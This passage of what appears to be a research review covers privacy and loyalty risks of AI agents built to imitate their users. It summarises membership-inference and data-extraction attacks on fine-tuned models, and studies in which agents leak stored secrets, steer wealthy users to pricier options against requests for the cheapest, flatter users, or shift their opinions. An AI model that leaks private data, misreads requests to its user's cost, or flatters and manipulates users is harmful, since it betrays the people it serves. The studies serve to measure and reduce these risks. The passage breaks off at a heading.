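A positive δ means that fine-tuning made the token more likely. Ilić and colleagues look only at places where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong, because training has little left to change where the model already predicts the right token. Training on that exact text still raises the right token's probability at these places, even if not by enough to make it the first choice. They divide the sum of the increases at these places by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

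They tested the method on 10,000 news passages used in training and 10,000 that were not, allowing it to flag 1% of the unused passages by mistake. The method identified 99.0% of the training passages when they retrained all the weights of Llama-2 7B, and 17.6% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights.

LoRA does not always protect the data this well. On another set of news articles, the method identified 46.7% of the passages used to train Llama-2 with LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also warns that the small number of trained weights can give a false impression of safety. Of the four defences it tested, only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers untrained.

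LoRA still looks like the better choice for an imitation agent. Guo and colleagues found that retraining all the weights made their imitation markedly worse, so a builder loses little by using LoRA instead. A small archive does not by itself protect the user. In a test where a smaller model was fully retrained on only 1,000 passages, the method identified 54% of them after one pass through the data and 90% after three.

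To run this test, an attacker needs the text of a message and the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which an agent that only chats doesn't supply. The test also produces false alarms. Suppose someone has 1,000 possible messages, ten of which the user really exchanged. At the LoRA detection rate of 17.6%, the test would find about two of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others. The test may be most useful to someone like Lena, who has copies of the messages she sent. If she had access to the model's probabilities, she could look for evidence that her brother's provider had trained on them.

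A leak would be worse if the model could supply private text that the attacker did not already have. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with names and email addresses from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They trained six small open models on pairs of names and addresses, then continued training on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked.

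Next, they had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it assigned the highest probability. They supplied no real addresses, yet the share of the 100 tested addresses that the models produced rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, in one comparison from 42% to 63%. The same fine-tuning did not improve a matching model that had never been trained on those addresses, so the increase depended on what the first model had learned earlier.

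Work email addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name, which makes them easier to reconstruct than most secrets. Recovery fell sharply when Li and colleagues tested random pairings without such a pattern. The attacker must also be able to train the model further, so the attack is mainly a danger to a user whose model file has been copied, and less so to one whose agent can only be reached through a chat window.

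### Facts the user never stated

When a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can make a reasonable guess about her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager, even if she hasn't described any of them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) use this example to distinguish memory, which stores what the user said, from inference, which draws conclusions the user never stated. The 18 ChatGPT users in their study were generally more curious than distressed about such inferences.

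In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer personal attributes from the posts of 520 real Reddit users. According to *SPARC* (2026), the team did not release the profiles because the material was too sensitive. Staab and some of those colleagues then helped create a public substitute, SynthPAI, a set of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people.

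Later work can trace an inference to its sources. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) links the people, places and habits in someone's posts in a graph, which a model uses to infer attributes such as age, income and occupation. It was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit comments. Simpler methods that read the posts directly were about as accurate on SynthPAI, but the graph let the system cite supporting posts for more than 98% of its predictions. A user could use these citations to find the few messages worth removing, and someone compiling a profile could use them to check their guesses.

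Deployed assistants already record a good deal about people's inner lives. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 users, who obtained their records under the GDPR and donated them. The researchers found no user request to save anything in 96% of cases, but they searched for words such as "remember" and may have missed requests phrased differently. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, mostly about health. These two figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human reviewers only 73% of the time. Just over half the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. What users had said directly supported 84% of the entries, so most of this information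 was not inferred.

Some facts also become sensitive only when software combines them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. An agent with all three pieces might mention the counselling when asked for a packing list. Checking each conversation for secrets before storing it would not prevent this, because no single conversation contains one.

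The researchers wrote 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems, each of which passed at most five stored items to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 22.9% with the complete history in the prompt and zero with no history. The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems, so a stronger model might behave quite differently.

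### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What can leak | The passages in the prompt, word for word or as hints | Memorised details, and whether a known text was in the training data |
| Who is best placed to get it | Anyone the agent answers, and any tool it uses | Someone with the model file or its token probabilities |
| Keeping secrets from one recipient | The builder can search only part of the archive | The same weights answer everybody |

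On this evidence, retrieval is the greater risk in everyday use, because it gives the model readable private text each time the agent replies. But it is easier to limit. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, supplying five stored items caused fewer disclosures than supplying the whole history. A builder could also leave family messages out of the search when a colleague writes, whereas the system in the Personal Imitation Game searched the whole archive for every message. Fine-tuning cannot be restricted this way, because a model that has learned something from family messages uses the same weights to answer the colleague.

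None of these experiments compared the two methods on the same personal archive, and combining them may create a further problem. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which stored facts are appropriate to share in a given setting. For example, a model trained to be helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Guo and colleagues' best imitations combined the two methods, so the most faithful agents may be especially prone to this problem.

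### What deletion achieves

Deleting a passage, its copies and any notes derived from it stops retrieval from using it again but, as Yang and colleagues point out, doesn't make a recipient forget what they have already learned. Removing only the sensitive word gives very little protection. Huang and colleagues rewrote their records to leave out the names of the conditions. One tax record, for example, no longer mentioned diabetes but still listed glucose monitors and insulin. With the privacy prompt, the guesser's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's replies was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% before the change. A user would have to remove the whole record and anything else that pointed to the same fact.

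Deletion from a model's weights is harder to confirm. The Enron experiment shows that a model can stop giving an answer without losing what it learned, so a provider can't demonstrate deletion just by asking the model a few questions. Li and colleagues had more encouraging results with explicit unlearning, in which the builder trains the model not to give the answers it should forget. Their attack was much weaker afterwards, but they tested no others, and they cite work in which later fine-tuning restored information that unlearning had suppressed.

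For an agent fine-tuned with LoRA, retraining without the deleted messages is more reliable than unlearning. Shi and colleagues' low training costs suggest there is little reason to depend on unlearning at this scale. Retraining would not affect copies that someone else had already made.

### What invented people cannot show

The invented people in these experiments have very small archives. Huang and colleagues gave each one 30 statements, and Yang and colleagues used four or five short conversations per case, whereas Wellyanto and colleagues' archive contained 434,085 messages. Real messages are full of jokes, exaggerations, outdated plans and arguments about other people's lives. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that early tests of profiling used clean material designed to contain sensitive facts, while most of what people write reveals little about them. A real archive could therefore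 be harder to interpret, or it could be easier because ten years of messages offer many more chances to find a clue. Synthetic data can't show which effect is stronger, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers have few real datasets to test this on.

The rules about what to share are artificial too. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate to share with each recipient, answering as three types of person who ranged from very private to unconcerned about privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This keeps the clearest cases, such as whether to give an employer the case number from divorce papers, and drops the ambiguous ones that are common in family life. The researchers also evaluated GPT-5 against these labels, which it had helped produce.

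The models in these tests were told to help a user rather than impersonate one. Telling an agent to write as its user would write might make it more discreet, if the user is discreet, or lead it to repeat the kind of confidences the user used to share. The secrets in Huang, Mireshghallah and Yang's experiments also belonged to the user. An agent could pass all three tests and still tell the user's mother what his sister had written to him. To measure that risk, researchers would need archives that include correspondents' messages, and would have to ask both the user and the correspondents which replies disclosed too much.

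## Experiments on whether the agent serves its user

An agent can keep its user's data private and still use it against the user. Branwen expects an agent with its user's values to be as trustworthy as the user, and many builders at least assume that an agent helps its user better when it knows more about them. Some researchers have tested this by giving agents more personal data and checking what they choose for the person. Others have studied whether people change their views, choices or writing after working with a model.

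### A $601 ticket

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for the most affordable flight to Chicago. The agent offers a $91 economy seat when it has no information about the user. When it has access to personal data, it finds three emails about finance and infers, without having been told to consider the user's wealth, that the user would pay more. It then recommends a $601 business-class ticket, even though the $91 seat is still available.

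To see how common this was, they ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each trial, the agent searched a catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. The catalogues covered flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science.

The users were 32 invented people, all named Alex, who were either wealthy or struggling financially and also differed in job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. They covered every combination of these five attributes, so each wealthy Alex had a struggling counterpart who matched in the other four. Each Alex asked for a neutral recommendation ("Find me a flight"), the cheapest option, the best quality, or something within a fixed limit, such as a flight under $200. The researchers then subtracted the average price recommended to struggling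 users from the average recommended to wealthy ones.

When the agents could look up the whole profile, 8 of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, while GPT-5.5's were $92 and $122. The average effect size (Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap against the usual spread of prices) was large for Opus, at 0.85, and small for GPT-5.5, at 0.26. Larger models were no safer, and the flight gap rose from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5.

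Most of the gap came from steering wealthy users towards higher prices. The flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended without personal data, while the flights recommended to struggling users cost $51 less. For insurance, wealthy users' recommendations cost $172 more and struggling users' cost $14 less.

### Which data changed the price

The study had 14 data conditions, including one in which the agent received no information about the user. The table shows the flight gap in the other 13 for four of the models.

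| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile, placed in the prompt | $153 | $134 | $136 | $249 |
| Whole profile, looked up on request | $107 | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without finances | −$11 | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Profile without employment | $117 | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Profile without health | $92 | $88 | $176 | $155 |
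| Profile without life events | $113 | $96 | $214 | $178 |
| Profile without neighbourhood | $119 | $99 | $214 | $178 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Two emails | $68 | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| Four emails | $53 | $76 | $122 | $129 |
| Six emails | $37 | $86 | $111 | $112 |
| Eight emails | $17 | $53 | $67 | $83 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $41 | $59 | $91 |

Blocking financial information almost closed the gap, while blocking any other kind of information left most of it in place and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 had no access to employment information, for example, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models relied more on the remaining signs of wealth. Some of the smaller increases may be noise.

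Even without a profile, an agent could work out a user's wealth from the inbox. Two of the ten emails concerned money. One had the subject line "Your Annual Tax Filing" and mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials. The gap shrank when the agent read the rest of the inbox, probably because the other emails diluted the financial information. Limiting how many messages an agent may read therefore gives little protection if the agent chooses which ones to read.

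A real archive contains thousands of messages, so the financial ones might have less influence. An agent that uses retrieval might never retrieve the tax email, because a search prompted by a flight request would be more likely to find old bookings, though these also show what a user can afford.

### Whether asking the agent to serve the user helped

Explicit requests helped narrow the price gap between wealthy and struggling users, especially when they included a number. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the flights recommended to wealthy users averaged only $20 more than those recommended to struggling users with Opus, and $21 more with GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored the request, recommending flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for struggling ones. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but again not for Gemini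 2.5 Flash.

The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed or that they had weighed price against something else, so a user who saw only the recommendations would have had little reason to object.

Priyanshu and colleagues kept the standing instructions neutral and did not test an order such as "never use my finances to choose a price", so their results can't show whether a provider could fix the problem with a better prompt. GPT-5-nano's results suggest that agents need not act on everything they read, since it looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but had a flight gap of only $13. It did less well with doctoral programmes, where its gap of $1,622 a year was larger than GPT-5's $1,061.

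The gaps in response to neutral requests don't prove that the agents harmed anyone, because a wealthy traveller may prefer business class and a struggling one may be glad to see the cheapest seats first. The clearest evidence of failure comes from users who asked for the cheapest option and received something else. That evidence is much weaker for Opus and GPT-5 than their overall gaps suggest.

An imitation agent may be more likely to make this mistake, because it is built to predict what the user would do. If the user has always flown business class, a request for the cheapest seat looks unlikely, like Nadia's resolution to stop betting. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be, because its agents were personalised assistants and were not told to act as Alex.

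### Agreeing with a familiar user

Personal data can also make a model agree with its user too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. Five models then gave personal advice with and without information about each student, and another model checked whether the advice found any fault with the person asking.

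A memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, so the problem is avoidable. Some of the effect did not come from knowing the user, since an artificial conversation unrelated to any student also increased agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents with long-term memory. The agents failed a test of excessive agreement 19.3% of the time without stored memories and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with them. The memories also led the agents to choose wrong settings when using other software. Such mistakes could matter more than excessive agreement when an agent acts alone, because the user may not see the action until it is done.

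### Writing with a model that takes a side

A model can also change its user's opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

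The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that participants would argue for the model's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the model favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small by conventional standards (*d* = 0.22 towards the favourable view and 0.19 towards the critical one), but they followed a task that took about six minutes. The effect on posts was still clear among participants who spent four to six minutes writing, so laziness doesn't fully explain it.

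Several of the same researchers later ran a stronger test, with two experiments involving 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who received biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. A third group, who read the model's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less towards the model's position, so writing with the model had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

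In the second experiment, researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who received the model's suggestions moved towards its position, while those of the control group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

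One possible reason is that suggestions change how people come up with ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people stopped searching their own memories for something to say and instead judged and developed what the model suggested. A user whose imitation agent drafts every reply would be in much the same position.

Neither opinion experiment used a model built on the participant's own writing, and in both the researchers made the model take a side. An imitation agent should mostly lean the way its user already does, so it would probably influence the user less in any one sitting. But its mistakes can still lean in a particular direction, as when Peng and colleagues' copies erred in favour of technology.

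Users might also find it harder to notice when an imitation agent misstates one of their opinions if it gets most of the others right. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of participants recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced when the model opposed their opinion, but only 10% did when it agreed with them. These experiments measured only short-term changes, so nobody knows whether such small errors would add up over months of use.

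### Personal details as a means of persuasion

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence that personal data can help a model change someone's decision. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers assigned the model one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of the participant's view, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement.

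For half the participants, the model tied its arguments to their work, income, household and values. It might tell someone that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". These participants changed their ranking 59.2% of the time, compared with 35.0% of those who heard arguments without such details. They also moved closer to the model's ranking. The researchers had assigned the rankings without regard to the participants, so the personal details made the advice more persuasive but could not have made it more suitable.

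Participants who received the personalised arguments felt more influenced, but did not rate the model as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A provider that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed the effect. Matching the model's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions. This may not hold for agents that only copy their user's style, because the study based the tone on a 20-question personality test and not on the participant's writing.

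*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) comes closer to an imitation agent. Its participants, aged 18 to 28, were facing a choice between two options, such as graduate school or a job. Some met AI-generated versions of their future selves, who described how life had turned out after each choice. When the system added a third option of its own, participants were more likely to adopt a new alternative than those who had only imagined their future. The added option may have been a good one they had overlooked, but people might also trust an idea more when it comes from an apparent future self than when it comes from a chatbot.

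### Voice and authorship

Models also change how people write, even when asked not to change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Those who had the model write much of the essay said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as those who wrote alone. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users. Heavy users chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may reflect who they were.

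A second test avoided that problem by giving three models the same 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed what some essays argued. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce them efficiently.

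Readers may also form the wrong idea of the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI assistance made people seem more politically extreme and less open to changing their minds. Writers were less willing to accept these two changes than any others the researchers asked about. The essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were neutral instead, but that study used different topics and measures.

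None of these models had learned the writer's style from earlier work, and a model that had might do less damage. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested a limited version of this idea. Their 176 participants wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with one-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o. Half supplied a short sample of their writing, which the software reduced to five features, such as tone and sentence structure.

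On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the assisted proposal and 0.85 points lower for the assisted cover letter than for the email. Part of the drop could be due to the different kinds of document. The effect of the writing sample is easier to interpret, because the researchers assigned it at random. The sample increased the sense of ownership by 0.43 points and the share of the final text that came from the model by about five percentage points.

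So the model contributed more of the text while its users felt more strongly that the text was theirs. That is good if the suggestions expressed what users wanted to say, but it makes a user's sense of authorship a poor measure of their control over an imitation agent. An agent could learn far more from a personal archive than five features of style, and no experiment here tested whether closer imitation would strengthen the effect.

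### Telling three failures apart

These experiments reveal three ways an agent can fail its user, each of which calls for a different test.

| Failure | What a test must compare | What more personal data may do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the user | The agent's belief and the user's own account | Correct the mistake |
| Reading the user correctly and using it against them | The agent's choice and the user's request | Give the agent more to misuse |
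| Shifting what the user wants | The user's views before and after, alongside a control group | Make the agent more persuasive |

Jain and colleagues' study shows that inferring a user's views correctly is not enough to serve that user well. In the study, 71% of students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences about their politics to be at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Where the inferences were accurate, the models' explanations of political topics moved towards the student's own views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A student who wanted a neutral explanation would have been better served by a model with less information about their politics.

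The $601 ticket is harder to classify because the agent was right that the user had money but may have misunderstood the request. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that some models take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with the user's income. If so, a price limit should fix the problem, as it did for most of the capable models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users when they set a limit, which looks more like using the information against them.

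A shift in what the user wants is the hardest failure to notice, because it can look as if the agent has become more accurate. Suppose an agent correctly predicts its user's opinion on 70 of 100 questions. After a year of reading and sending its drafts, the user has adopted the agent's position on ten of the other 30. On a new test the agent would score 80%, even though it had learned nothing about the user. To detect the change, researchers would need the user's answers from before they started using the agent, and a comparison group to show how much people's opinions change without one.

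## Studies of people who meet an imitation of themselves

Few people have had an imitation agent made from their own data, so the first studies asked people to imagine one. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at the University of British Columbia asked 20 people of various ages and backgrounds how they would feel about eight invented uses of AI clones. The researchers summarised the answers as three risks in The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. "Doppelgänger-phobia" is fear of one's double, and of anyone who might use it to exploit or displace the original. "Identity fragmentation" is the sense of being less unique, or less of a single person, because a replica exists. The third risk, "living memories", comes from clones of people one knows. Someone who keeps talking to the clone of a former partner, for example, may misremember the partner or grow too attached to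 the clone.

None of the 20 participants had met a clone. Researchers have since built some clones, several of them at the same university, and the results so far support the worry about identity more than the fear of a double.

### Friends who talk to the copy

For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn, all under 35. Fourteen of them imagined having a clone that, for instance, commented on friends' posts for them. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 of their messages, which the researchers used to build a chatbot of each person on GPT-4. Three friends of each person talked to the chatbot for five minutes, knowing it was a clone, and the six read the transcripts afterwards.

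Ten of the 14 liked the idea of handing over routine contact. Six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to be contacted this way, because it would show that the user was making no effort. Danaher and Nyholm's example of the man who sends his duplicate to chat with his wife therefore seems to apply to less close relationships too, at least for some people.

Participants also expected to start behaving like their clones. Some welcomed this because they could copy traits they already wanted to work on. Others felt pressured, because friends used to the clone's manner would expect the same from them. The worry that a person will end up imitating the copy is more specific than the identity worry Lee and colleagues described. It is still a prediction, since nobody in the study lived with a clone long enough to test it.

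The clones made mistakes even in five minutes. When one friend asked for the worst film the user had ever seen, the clone named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew the user had never watched it. Another friend found a clone so much friendlier than the real person that it felt like being "catfished".

All the users said they would take responsibility for such errors and put things right with the friend, though they would also blame the developers. Most of the friends, though, would let a small error pass and would mention a serious one only to somebody close. Friends also expected to believe a clone more readily when they didn't know the user well. A user might therefore get the fewest complaints from the people his clone misleads most, and a clone that learns from corrections would not learn from the errors these people leave unreported.

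Most participants did not worry about what a clone might disclose, because they assumed they would control what it knew. The leakage experiments suggest that they were too optimistic.

### A clone as counsellor

The largest study of people talking to their own clones concerns mental health support. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 180 people with mild difficulties. Each person first spent about eight minutes comforting a chatbot that played a friend with imposter syndrome, and sent it at least ten messages. For 60 people, the researchers built a clone that copied their writing style. For another 60, the clone also copied how they gave support, such as whether they tended to offer advice, compliments or sympathy. Both kinds of clone played a future self who had got through the person's current troubles. The remaining 60 talked to "Sam", a generic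 counsellor that followed the same approach and knew only their name.

After about ten minutes with the clone or Sam, participants filled in a questionnaire on how engaged they had felt. Those with a clone also rated from 1 to 5 how believable it was as their future self. The ratings split into two clusters, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as believable.

| Group | People | Average engagement score |
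|---|---|---|
| Sam | 60 | 23.4 |
| Either clone, everybody | 120 | 22.4 |
| Style clone, found believable | 29 | 25.0 |
| Style-and-support clone, found believable | 35 | 25.3 |
| Either clone, not found believable | 56 | about 19.3 |

(The last figure follows from the others.)

Shirvani and colleagues report that clones increased engagement, but this is true only if the 56 people who didn't believe in their clone are left out. With everybody included, there was no significant difference, and the clones' average was slightly below Sam's. Leaving out the doubters makes the comparison unfair, because people who found Sam unconvincing still count towards Sam's score. People may also have rated their clone as more believable because they enjoyed the conversation. The random assignment supports the conclusion that a clone was about as engaging as a stranger on average, and probably divided people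 more.

The clones also did not clearly raise participants' motivation for therapy or their willingness to use such a tool. The study did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved. Ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 people with clones came back for another conversation, and their engagement had barely changed (from 22.0 to 21.7). This is some evidence against a novelty effect, though people who disliked their clone may have been less likely to return.

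The participants' comments help to explain the split. Some stopped believing in the clone when it knew nothing about their career or relationships, which a builder could fix with more data. Others couldn't accept a clone that was kinder and wiser than they felt they were. "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person," one wrote. More data would not have helped these participants, and might have made the contrast worse.

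Disbelief was a much more common complaint than dread. However, the researchers had screened out people who strongly opposed using AI for mental health, and those people may be the most likely to fear an imitation of themselves. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common that fear is.

The study's clones used a name and a short conversation with an imaginary friend, so they contained no correspondents' secrets and almost nothing about the user's past. Just over half of the participants still gave their clone at least the middle score for believability. That is far from good enough to fool a sibling, but it may be enough for an agent that talks only to its user.

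### Why clinicians advised against a perfect copy

In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), 16 mental health experts and six prospective users discussed what a self-clone should be like. One expert thought a perfect clone would be a mistake because it would reproduce a client's narcissism, insecurities, fears and judgements. A client who often calls himself useless would hear that again, in his own phrasing, from software that seems to know him. Another expert feared this could send a person into a depressive spiral.

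Such a judgement may not have started with the client. One expert described how people come to think of themselves as narcissists after a partner has called them that. A clone built from such a client's writing would repeat the partner's insult as if it were the client's own insight.

The experts also expected clients to change, since that is the point of counselling. A clone that isn't updated after the first session could hold a client to beliefs they have since given up, while one that updates after every conversation could treat a bad week as a lasting change in personality. Shirvani and colleagues suggest that a clone might wait for a pattern to repeat before adopting it.

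They mainly recommend copying selectively. A clone could keep the client's humour and vocabulary but leave out the self-contempt, and present the remaining differences as those of a future self who has recovered. The prospective users wanted something similar. One asked for a clone that represented "a person that I want to become" and would hold them to account. But too much kindness can seem dismissive to someone who is depressed, or excuse behaviour that needs to change.

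The clients whom clinicians most want to protect from an exact copy are those with a low opinion of themselves, but these clients may also find the safer, selective copy hardest to believe. In the earlier experiment, some people with a low opinion of themselves doubted their kinder future selves.

The experts disagreed on some questions of identity. One wanted the clone to say "we" so that the client would feel accompanied. Another thought this might lead to "personality splitting" in some people and preferred a clearly separate clone. Neither had seen a client use a clone. The interviews relied on descriptions and examples, and all but one of the experts had little or no experience with AI tools. They know a lot about how people talk to themselves, but their predictions about clones still need testing.

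### Recognising oneself in an agent that is wrong

People can also accept a poor imitation. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the United Kingdom help design agents to represent them on household energy. Each person answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and tried out the agent. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five situations, such as letting a company decide when to charge an electric car.

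Most participants felt that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. Yet when participants and their agents answered separately, their answers only partly matched. The agents were also more alike than the people were, and more decisive and abstract. Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine", meaning that people who help to make an agent come to trust it and then miss its errors.

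That explanation is plausible but unproven, since no group received an agent without helping to design it. Also, few people have firm opinions on energy tariffs, so when an agent states a clear preference about them, its user may adopt the preference and then feel understood, which is close to narrative deference. People would probably notice sooner if an agent stated a preference about religion or family that wasn't theirs.

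If users can reject a clone because it is kinder than they are and approve of one that answers differently from them, then whether they recognize themselves in a clone is a poor test of its accuracy. A provider that asks "Does this sound like you?" should also compare the clone's answers with those the user gave before seeing the clone's.

### Conclusions drawn from people's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react when software shows them what it can infer about them. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draws conclusions from those facts, with links to the messages behind each conclusion. In 90-minute sessions, 18 regular ChatGPT users browsed their results. Each chose six conclusions that stood out, and the tool added six that it classed as especially sensitive. One person had only 11 to rate, so participants rated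 215 in total.

Participants considered 77% of the conclusions accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. They scored 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset" when asked about their feelings afterwards. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising. Intrusive conclusions scored 3.2 for comfort when they were expected and 1.7 when they were surprising, while conclusions that were neither intrusive nor surprising scored 4.8. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when the tool suggested that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to work it out from her chats.

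Participants were uncomfortable slightly more often with conclusions they considered inaccurate (22) than with those they considered accurate (15). Many of the errors came from text that people had entered for other purposes. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed for a class on acting for business, and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Personal archives are full of such material, and an imitation agent that made the same mistake could tell the user's friend, in the first person, about an interest in acting.

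Comfort also depended on who would use a conclusion and what it was about.

| Who would use it, and for what | All conclusions | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Imitation agents do badly on both counts, because they need to know about relationships to answer friends and relatives convincingly, and they act for the user. But the bottom row may overstate the objection to agents, because it combines an unfamiliar company with an unfamiliar kind of action. About half of the participants couldn't distinguish such tools from advertisers because they found the idea too abstract.

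### Going back through an archive

Careful builders ask users to look through their archive and remove anything too private. At two seconds a message, reading the 434,085 messages used in *Who are you?* would take about 241 hours, or six working weeks.

Reading a tool's conclusions about oneself can also be painful. One woman in Monteiro and colleagues' study came across a conclusion about her perseverance that the tool had drawn from a period when she was caring for someone and taking demanding courses. She said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles", and she was startled by how much she had told OpenAI. That one conclusion caused her distress, but she was also interested in what the tool had found. Other participants enjoyed looking back, and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

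Accounts from outside the laboratory are just as mixed. Shirvani and colleagues recount that the artist Michelle Huang used GPT-3 and her childhood diaries to talk to an imitation of her younger self, and found it unexpectedly healing. The singer Grimes called her own chatbot's grasp of her inner monologue "terrifying". In the clinicians' interviews, one expert warned that working through trauma with a clone, without a professional present, could bring up memories before a client was ready for them.

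No study here set out to measure this burden, so we don't know how many users would find it too much. The woman's reaction casts doubt on one obvious remedy, having software read the archive and show the user a short list of sensitive items. A short summary was enough to upset her, even though she had not reread her old chats, and a list of the most sensitive items would consist largely of similar summaries. A kinder design might let users exclude a whole period or correspondent without opening anything, although they would have to trust the software to find everything they want excluded.

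### The controls people ask for

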